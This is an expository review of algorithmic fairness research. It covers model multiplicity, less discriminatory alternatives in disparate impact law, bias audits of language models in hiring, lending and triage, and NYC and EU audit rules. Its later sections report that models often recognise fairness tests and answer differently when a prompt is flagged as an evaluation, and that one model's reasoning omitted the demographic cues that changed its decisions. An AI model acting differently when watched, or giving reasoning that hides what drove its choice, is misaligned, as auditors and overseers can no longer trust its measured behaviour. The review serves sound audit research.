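Randomly drawn models had much larger gaps than the least disparate ones, though drawing many and keeping the least disparate helped in some cases. With a tolerance of 2 points on German Credit, the least disparate of 40 random draws would have a gap about 46% smaller than that of the most accurate model. On Heritage Health, random draws from the full set helped little, but draws from logistic regressions did better. Dai and colleagues also prove that in large datasets, nearly all the models in the set lose about as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, so a company that accepts a 2-point loss and picks a model at random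 should expect to lose about 2 points.

These results show what is possible in principle, but ordinary training may never produce many of the models in the set. Dai and colleagues also had to estimate each person's probability, and they used those estimates to measure both accuracy and disparity. Setting separate cutoffs by group uses the protected attribute directly, and legal scholars disagree about when that is allowed.

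Removing a gap can also change a much larger share of one group's decisions than another's. On German Credit, it reversed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, partly because women were the smaller group, so each reversal changed their selection rate more.

### Prison releases in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, searched for better alternatives to RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess whether inmates are likely to reoffend. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and counted people as reoffenders if they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years. They then trained simple points-based scoring systems and searched among those within 1% of the best for the ones with the smallest gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality.

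The table shows results for people released in 2019, whom the researchers excluded from the training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders whom the model classified correctly.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Largest gap in false positive rates | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
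| Boosted decision trees | 70.7% | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Points systems, before the search | 70.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest score from any of 78 models found by the search | 70.6% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

The boosted trees and the ordinary points systems were almost equally accurate, but their largest gaps in false positive rates were 11.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. The choice between these model types therefore affected the gap more than the search did. In the training data, the lowest-score rule cut the ordinary points systems' false positive gap from 30 points to 14. By 2019 the ordinary systems' gap was only 2.5 points, so there was little left to reduce. The training data were unusual because, for 2015 to 2018, they included only people who had reoffended.

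The small number of women also makes the remaining gaps uncertain. Women accounted for under 4% of all releases. If the share was the same in 2019, the test data included about 70 women, of whom perhaps 20 to 25 reoffended. Classifying one of those who reoffended differently would change the women's false negative rate by 4 or 5 percentage points, about as much as the gaps in the table.

The 78 models mostly agreed about individuals. Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Singh and Castillo built on a result by Black, Raghavan and Barocas to extend the disagreement bound to sets of any size. For 78 models that are wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of the ordinary points systems, their formula guarantees only 54% agreement. But the search kept only models with nearly the smallest disparity it could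 find, and all of them had to follow the same rules about which factors could raise a score, so the 78 models are not typical of all good models.

When models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score. Compared with the ordinary points systems, this reduced false positives from 43% to 28% of non-reoffenders but raised false negatives from 17% to 31% of reoffenders. Haghighat and colleagues instead edit the predictions until the models agree, using records with known outcomes to decide which model to correct. They acknowledge that resolving disagreements does not by itself fix a bias all the models share.

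### The duty to search for a less discriminatory alternative

This range of models matters in American disparate impact law. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a company can justify a disparity as a business necessity, for instance because its model predicts loan defaults accurately. In the last step of the case, the person suing can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, a procedure that meets the company's needs equally well with a smaller disparity.

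Federal support for these rules is weakening, but the argument from multiplicity does not depend on who enforces them. If many equally accurate models exist, a company cannot defend a gap just by showing that its model is accurate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that alternatives exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that companies should therefore make reasonable efforts to find them. People who sue have rarely been able to know whether an alternative existed, and companies have had little reason to look for one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) also wrote of a "crisis of justifiability" about individual decisions, because an applicant whom one model rejects and an equally accurate one accepts can reasonably ask why the company chose the first.

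Laufer and colleagues show that a company can truthfully claim it cannot reduce the gap without losing accuracy only if its model is very accurate. In the invented example above, 50% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, so a perfect model would have a gap of 10 points. Model 2 is the best possible rule with no gap, since it selects everyone who is qualified and only 20 of the 520 who are not. Any model that performs no better than Model 2 therefore has a possible alternative with no gap and at least equal performance. Few real models are accurate enough for the company's claim to be true. But the proof assumes that someone knows every applicant's true outcome when making the decisions, so it doesn't show that a builder could find the alternative.

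A company might also object that the search would take too long. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that a company with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to that model as it likes. If the law counted only substantial improvements as alternatives, a company that had come close would be safe.

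### Gains that vanish on new data

The more serious difficulty is showing that an alternative would still be better for future applicants. By the time a case reaches court, the plaintiff may have data on everyone the company's model has assessed. They could then construct a rule that selects everyone who succeeded in the company's old data and every recent applicant. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap among recent applicants, but it would be useless for making decisions. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to consider how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, and to be wary of alternatives much more complex than the original.

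A similar problem can arise when two models look identical during development and only later data show that the company deployed the more disparate one. Laufer and colleagues suggest judging the company's past conduct by the data it had at the time. To improve future decisions, however, it makes sense to use everything now known.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a formal test that accounts for limited data. The null hypothesis is that no alternative model is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. A model that was more accurate but equally fair would therefore count as an alternative. With a small sample, the test could easily miss an alternative that exists.

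Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search. They split each dataset into three parts, trained 10,000 models on the first, and repeatedly drew 100 of them at random. From each 100, they chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second part and evaluated it on the third. The table compares the chosen models with the average candidate. Utility rises with true positives and falls with false positives.

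| Data and model | How the candidates differed | Change in gap | Change in utility | Chosen model was the least disparate on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% of searches |
| Adult, logistic regression | training sample | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | seed | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Adult, random forest | training sample | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
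| German Credit, decision tree | training sample | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | training sample | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit, random forest | seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit, random forest | training sample | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

All four reductions on Adult were statistically significant, and with random forests the search also improved utility. On German Credit, none of the changes in the gap was significant, and the search picked the least disparate of 100 models hardly more often than the 1% expected from random guessing. The smallest of 100 measured gaps is often small partly by luck, and with only 1,000 people in the dataset, luck could easily outweigh the real differences between models. The gaps on German Credit were also small to begin with. The results on Adult are less certain than they look, because every repeat of the search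 used the same three-way split of the data.

The search was also deliberately basic. It changed only the seed or the training sample and never used the protected attribute in training. A method designed to reduce the gap, like the one Coston and colleagues use, could reduce it further.

In more than 60% of cases with random forests on the Adult dataset, the search did not select the candidate model that later proved least disparate. Some legal scholars have suggested penalising companies that considered a less discriminatory model and rejected it. Laufer and colleagues advise against this because a company that searches in good faith will often have such a model in its records.

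## Audits of language models that rate, rank or select people

Employers can also screen applicants with a general-purpose language model, giving it written instructions instead of training it on their own records. Those instructions are part of the system, so an auditor who words them differently is testing a slightly different system. Researchers have audited many such models since 2023, mostly with the same experimental design, but have reached different conclusions about which groups the models favour.

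### Identical applications under different names

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for details that signal the applicant's race or sex, usually the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan used this design on human employers. A language model is easier to test because the auditor can submit the same application under every name, and the model scores each version without access to the others. Any consistent difference in scores must then come from the names, so the auditor needs no control variables.

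In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) show how comparing selection rates differs from testing whether ratings change when the race and sex indicated in an application change. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. If a 4 also counted, it selected white applicants more often, and if a 3 counted too, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, and even exact rates could not have shown whether the model favoured a group or the group had better applicants. The researchers therefore rewrote each application eight times, once for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models generally rated the versions for women and minority applicants moderately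 higher.

The effect of a name is a narrower estimand than the disparity among real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a model that deleted every name before scoring would pass a test that varies only names, but could still penalise applicants for other things that correlate with race. When they removed names and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left.

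### Audits from 2023 and 2024

The earliest audits tested models that are now obsolete, so the results are mainly useful for showing how audits can disagree. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found a preference for women and non-white people, as Gaebler's team did. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) and *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mostly found a preference for white people.

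| Audit | Models | Task | Signal | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan or visa | race and sex stated, or names | women and non-white people |
| Gaebler and colleagues | eight, including GPT-3.5 | rate real applications from 1 to 5 | names, pronouns and titles | women and minority applicants |
| An and colleagues | five, including GPT-3.5 | write an email accepting or rejecting an applicant | first names | white applicants over Hispanic ones |
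| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | score résumés from 1 to 100 | full names | white applicants, with one of three prompts |

Three of the four audits included GPT-3.5, so the choice of model cannot explain all of the disagreement. But Gaebler's and Armstrong's teams used different releases of GPT-3.5 and different names, résumés and instructions, and the published results do not show which difference mattered.

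Comparisons within a single audit are more informative. When Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate a résumé, white names scored about one point higher out of 100 than Black, Hispanic or Asian names. When they asked how likely it would be to hire the candidate, race had no significant effect. Tamkin and colleagues found a much smaller preference for non-white people when only a name signalled race than when the prompt stated race, and for Black names the preference was not significant.

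The gap between groups also depended on the applicants' stated qualifications. When An and colleagues had one model, Mistral 7B, write to applicants described in the prompt as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 53% of those with white men's names and 43% of those with white women's names. When the prompt did not mention qualifications, both rates were about 77%, and for "highly qualified" applicants both were about 98%. An audit that uses only strong résumés could therefore miss a large gap among borderline candidates.

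### Newer models and more realistic prompts

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether racial bias in language models' hiring decisions had changed over time. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on each candidate. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. It favoured white names by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

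One possible cause is post-training, the stage in which developers correct a model's behaviour. The published version of Gaebler's audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), also suggests this. But one model is weak evidence about a whole generation of models, and Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured non-white people in Tamkin's tests.

Later audits also differ on which groups the models favour. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used 332,044 real job adverts to test several mid-sized open models. Most tended to favour a man over an equally qualified woman, especially for better-paid jobs. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan,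 2025) also found that some screening systems discriminated specifically against Black men. An audit that pools Black men and Black women can miss this bias.

Most of these prompts were much simpler than a real employer's. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave four open models simple prompts that told them not to discriminate, and found racial gaps of about 2 points or less. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates and women.

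When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading commercial models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Deleting the company's language about diversity made little difference. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

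How much such gaps matter depends on the share of applicants the employer interviews. A 12-point gap violates the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's interview rate is below 60%. A 2-point gap violates it only when that rate is below 10%, but popular jobs can easily have rates that low.

### Clues other than names

Removing names from résumés does not prevent group disparities. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnic group and sex. The models favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. A model could infer ethnicity from languages alone. But these details can also carry other information. An employer might value Mandarin even if the advert does not ask for it, so the experiment measures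 the effect of the whole set of details, not of ethnicity alone.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of signalling that a user is Black or white, including first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. The study used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice. Names changed the answers, but Black and white names changed them in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.99 across prompts, compared with 0.89 for explicit labels. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users with some signals and less favourable with others. A model that treats Black and white names alike may therefore still treat Black and white users differently when it learns their race in another way.

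### Rating and ranking requests for aid

Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that much of the disagreement between audits comes from the task format. Lukk gave 14 models 600 fictitious requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models rated requests one at a time, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them. The table shows differences in treatment relative to white claimants, with positive numbers meaning better treatment.

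| Group | Rating, in points on a scale of 1 to 5 | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | no significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

The differences are small, and they are significant in opposite directions only for Asian claimants. The models received one request at a time when rating but several at once when ranking, so the experiment can't show whether the reversal came from the kind of answer or from the presence of other claimants.

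Lukk also compared transparent tests with disguised ones. In a transparent test, the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names. Nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. In a disguised test, the claimants' circumstances differed too, with each group appearing equally often in each situation. Equal splits almost disappeared, and the gap rose to $121.

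Lukk suggests that the models may recognise the transparent tests and give the socially desirable answer. But the $121 is an average of absolute gaps, so chance differences do not cancel out, and some of the increase could be noise from the varied circumstances. Lukk also acknowledges that equal shares may be the right answer to identical requests.

### A test in hiring, lending and medical triage

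In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Most of the requests concerned job applications, consumer credit or emergency medical triage. For each field, they combined 12 fictitious profiles with the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

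Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across three fields and three formats. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing with a method that limits the expected share of false findings. They mainly tested whether the result for Black job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The result differed between the two formats by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

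Black applicants were still rated higher than white applicants, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending, and both 95% intervals were above zero. Tested alone, the lending result would have a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but one result out of 36 needs a p-value of about 0.0014 to survive the correction by itself. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that the data are compatible with a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings.

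In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall. The rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. A gap of this size is far too small to violate the four-fifths rule.

### Planted disparities

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected a disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and repeating their analysis.

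| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates tracked the sizes of the planted disparities, but the analysis clearly distinguished only the two larger disparities from zero. The disputed effects are below 0.10.

This check also tests only the statistical analysis. Because the researchers planted the disparities in the rankings, the check cannot show whether the models associated the names with the intended groups. Gaebler's team tested this by asking its models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases over 90% of the answers matched. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure this association, so weak signals from the names could partly explain their null result.

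### Equivalence bounds

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference at least as large as a chosen margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the sizes Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. They counted a difference that large as ruled out if the whole 90% interval fell between the negative and positive margins.

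| Black and white job applicants | Estimated difference | Far end of the 90% interval | Margin | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.084 | 0.090 | yes |
| Ranking, original data | 0.03 positions | 0.174 | 0.067 | no |
| Ranking, with extra data | 0.008 positions | 0.052 | 0.067 | yes |

The researchers collected the extra ranking data after seeing that the original estimate was too imprecise. They disclosed this and kept the new data out of the 36 planned comparisons.

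The rating result only narrowly rules out Lukk's figure, and an advantage of 0.08 points is still possible. The ranking tests could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of the size Lukk reported could exist in either field. The margins come from an earlier experiment, not from a judgement about how much disparity is acceptable, and an auditor would have to justify that judgement separately.

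Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's aid requests on their five models. Like Lukk, they estimated higher ratings for Black claimants and lower ranks for Asian claimants, but both intervals included zero. Something about the aid requests may produce the reversal, though this evidence is too weak to confirm it. The ranking rules may also matter, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while the earlier audits required a strict order, which forces a model to choose between equal candidates.

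Their result applies to short prompts in which names are the only signal, mostly with the models' reasoning turned off. It does not contradict Karvonen and Marks, who found large gaps only after adding details about the employer or the selection standard. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the hiring ratings on two models with reasoning turned on, the advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This exploratory test covered one field and did not include a realistic company prompt.

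### List order and mismatched applications

Vohra and Ravikiran compared the effect of list order on rankings with the effects of race and sex. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049. The gap could be due to chance, so list order mattered about as much as race or sex, but not reliably more. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) incorrectly cites Vohra and Ravikiran as finding that the choice between rating and ranking had effects rivalling the demographic ones.

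An auditor can remove the effect of candidate order by placing each group equally often in each position, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. An employer might not do this, and if its software sorted applicants by surname, for example, a small advantage for the first candidate could become a disparity between ethnic groups.

The researchers also nearly reported a large effect of wording. They reworded the rating instruction for a smaller set of job applications, but the schedule for this test had paired Black names with weaker applications. With one new wording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with white names 3.43, a difference of −0.32 standard deviations. With the original wording, the averages were already 2.96 and 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06.

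The main experiment avoided this error by pairing every application with every name. An auditor who tests only a sample of these pairs must check that the applications are still equally strong across groups.

### When models recognise the test

Vohra and Ravikiran investigated Lukk's explanation for equal treatment with four kinds of ranking prompt. The first contained four copies of one application with names from different racial groups, and the second gave each copy a different hobby or neighbourhood instead. The third and fourth contained applications of varying quality, with names from different groups in the third and, as a placebo, from only one group in the fourth. The researchers then asked the models what each request was for, first with a list of possible answers and later in an open question.

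| Ranking prompt | All candidates tied | Model chose "fairness test" from a list | Model described a fairness test in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, different racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, one racial group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

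Lukk had found that models split money equally when applicants differed only in race or sex, but not when their reasons for needing help differed. Those reasons are relevant to who deserves help, so a hobby, which is irrelevant, is a better comparison. The models treated hobbies just as they treated race, which suggests that they may rank otherwise identical applications equally. But they also took the hobby prompts for fairness tests, which could explain the equal rankings too, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, an auditor can learn little from a transparent ranking test about how a model compares applicants who really differ.

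Given a list of answers, the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of placebo prompts, in which race did not vary, which shows how misleading such a list can be. Placebos are also useful for measuring disparities. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that some résumé-ranking models were about as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or sex. An auditor who changed only the names could mistake that general instability for bias.

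*Value Leakage* (2026) gives more direct evidence that labelling a prompt as a test can change the result. It studies how a model's own values influence its answers, not demographic bias. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this influence in almost all the models tested. If demographic bias responds the same way, an audit whose prompts are recognisable as tests will understate it.

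Measuring how often models recognise tests is difficult. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that leading models can often tell evaluations from ordinary use. But the ranking of models by this ability could change depending on which model had generated the examples of ordinary use. Questions that detected recognition well in one model sometimes did little better than chance in another.

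## What audit rules and standards fix, and what they leave open

Researchers who audit language models choose their own groups, prompts and metrics. When a law requires an audit, the regulator makes some of those choices in advance. New York City gives auditors of hiring software a formula, while the European Union mostly requires companies to examine their systems for bias and document their choices.

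### New York City's formula

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its rule on how to run the test took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The table, based on DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), shows which choices the rule settles.

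| Choice | What the rule settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an applicant | anyone who submitted what the employer requires, in the required format | what the employer requires |
| Groups | sex, race or ethnicity, and every combination of the two | whether to add age, disability or anything else |
| Groups under 2% of the data | the auditor must report their size and selection rate | whether to calculate their impact ratio |
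| People of unknown race or sex | the auditor leaves them out and reports how many there are | whether to report how many of them the tool selected |
| Data | records from real use, unless there are too few | which period, and whether to pool several employers' records |
| Metric | the impact ratio | whether to add others |
| Cutoff for scores | the median of the whole sample | whether to add others |
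| Pass mark | none | whether to declare a pass at all |

The definition of an applicant is narrower than the federal one, which can include people who have only expressed interest. If the 60 incomplete applications in the earlier hiring example lacked something the employer required, they would probably not count, and the employer would publish a ratio of 0.96 instead of 0.82.

Federal agencies' retreat from the four-fifths rule does not change this calculation, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule. But the city took its race and sex categories from a federal reporting form, so a change to that form could change the comparisons.

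When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates a scoring rate for each group:

scoring rate(*g*) = members of *g* who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all members of *g*

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 37.5% of white applicants score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants, so the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.58. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although the employer might be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

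Few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants, so an impact ratio calculated at the median score can understate the disparity among the people they interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, giving women an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the ratio is 6/14, or 0.43. For this reason, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

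### Small groups and pooled data

Another of DCWP's examples, for a tool that selects people for interviews, has 23 impact ratios, and only one is below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. These women make up less than 1% of the applicants, so the auditor may leave out their ratio if they give a reason. The next lowest ratio is 0.81. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rule and disagree about whether any group's ratio is below 0.8.

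The example also contains an error, which readers can find because DCWP printed the counts. In the table by race, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table by race and sex, it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total. The second table leaves out 13 Hispanic applicants, but even if the tool had selected all of them, the total would be 185, not 204. If the second table is right, the ratio for Hispanic applicants is about 0.84.

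Pooling records from several employers can conceal a much larger disparity at one of them. An employer may rely on pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, a ratio of 0.60, and 150 of 300 men and 165 of 300 women at a larger company. Together, the companies selected 200 of 400 men and 195 of 400 women, so the first company can publish a ratio of 0.975. That figure may fairly summarize the tool's results across both companies, but it poorly describes outcomes for women who apply to the first.

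The rule allows an auditor to use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it does not define that phrase. Statistical significance is normally a property of a result, and no sample size guarantees it.

### People whose race or sex is unknown

In the interview example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues show how much such people could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie within these limits:

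*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the 250 people of unknown race were all counted as Black, the selection rate would be between 27% (170/640, if none of them were selected) and 66% (420/640, if all of them were). With the white selection rate held at 52%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

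Those limits are extreme, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. The auditor could narrow them by reporting one extra count, the number of the 250 that the tool selected, which the rule does not require. If the tool selected 120, the lowest ratio would arise if all 130 people it rejected were Black and none of the 120 were. The limits would then be 0.63 and 1.10, which is still a wide range.

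Gerchick and colleagues applied their method to employers' published audits. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if applicants with missing information had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. An employer with many unknown applicants therefore cannot establish much from its published ratios alone.

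### What employers published

Gerchick and her co-authors spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Of these reports, 75% used records from real use, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make the source clear. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every large group a similar scoring rate whether or not the real tool favours one of them.

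Auditors also disagreed about the formula. The impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the denominator is the highest rate of any group, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. If a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of the largest group and 42% of a third, the third group's ratio is 0.70 against the small group and 0.84 against the largest.

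About half the audits (53%) had at least one ratio below 0.8, and none of those ratios came from comparing men with women overall. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of 13 audit reports, found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one below 0.8. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against a tool, especially if the group is small.

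Some reports gave results for the same tool and data at several selection thresholds, so readers could see whether the threshold mattered. Most of the other choices were harder to trace. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and when a report used pooled data, they often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. When employers repeated an audit in 2024, some used newer records, some combined old and new records, and some seemed to use records from the same period as the earlier audit.

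A reader usually cannot find out which analyses the auditor tried and discarded. The employer must publish a summary of its most recent audit, including the data source, counts, rates and ratios, but the summary need not list other periods, samples or comparison groups that the auditor considered. Some employers and auditors also replaced earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

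### How well the city checked the audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same audits.

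These two reviews applied the same law to the same documents but reached different verdicts. The difference may have come more from effort than from ambiguous wording. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Complaints were also an unreliable way to find violations, because 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations. Penalties for employers can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

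### Data and documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its main duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

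The Act covers many of the choices that can change a finding of disparity. Its data provisions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*) address labelling, cleaning and combining records, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Providers must also examine their data for possible biases. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes a further requirement that data be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.

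Providers must then write technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, it must include:

- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the methods of cleaning data, such as how the provider detected outliers
- the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory effects
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed
- the system's accuracy for the specific people or groups it is meant for

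A company that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, as the maker of the hospital algorithm did, would have to record that assumption if its system were high-risk. But the list specifies no disparity metric, comparison group or acceptable gap, so two providers with identical systems could choose different metrics and both give good reasons.

The documentation might reveal some of the alternatives that a provider tried, because "all test reports" could include tests of rejected models, though it could also mean only tests of the finished system. The list does not expressly require the provider to report what the disparity would have been with another cleaning method or model. For example, a provider that replaced outliers would have to describe how, but could leave out how large the gap was when it kept them.

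The main readers of this documentation are regulators and the bodies that certify products. National authorities that enforce equality law can also request it through the regulator, but a rejected job applicant has no right to request it under these provisions. Small and medium-sized companies may submit a simplified version, so the amount of detail will vary.

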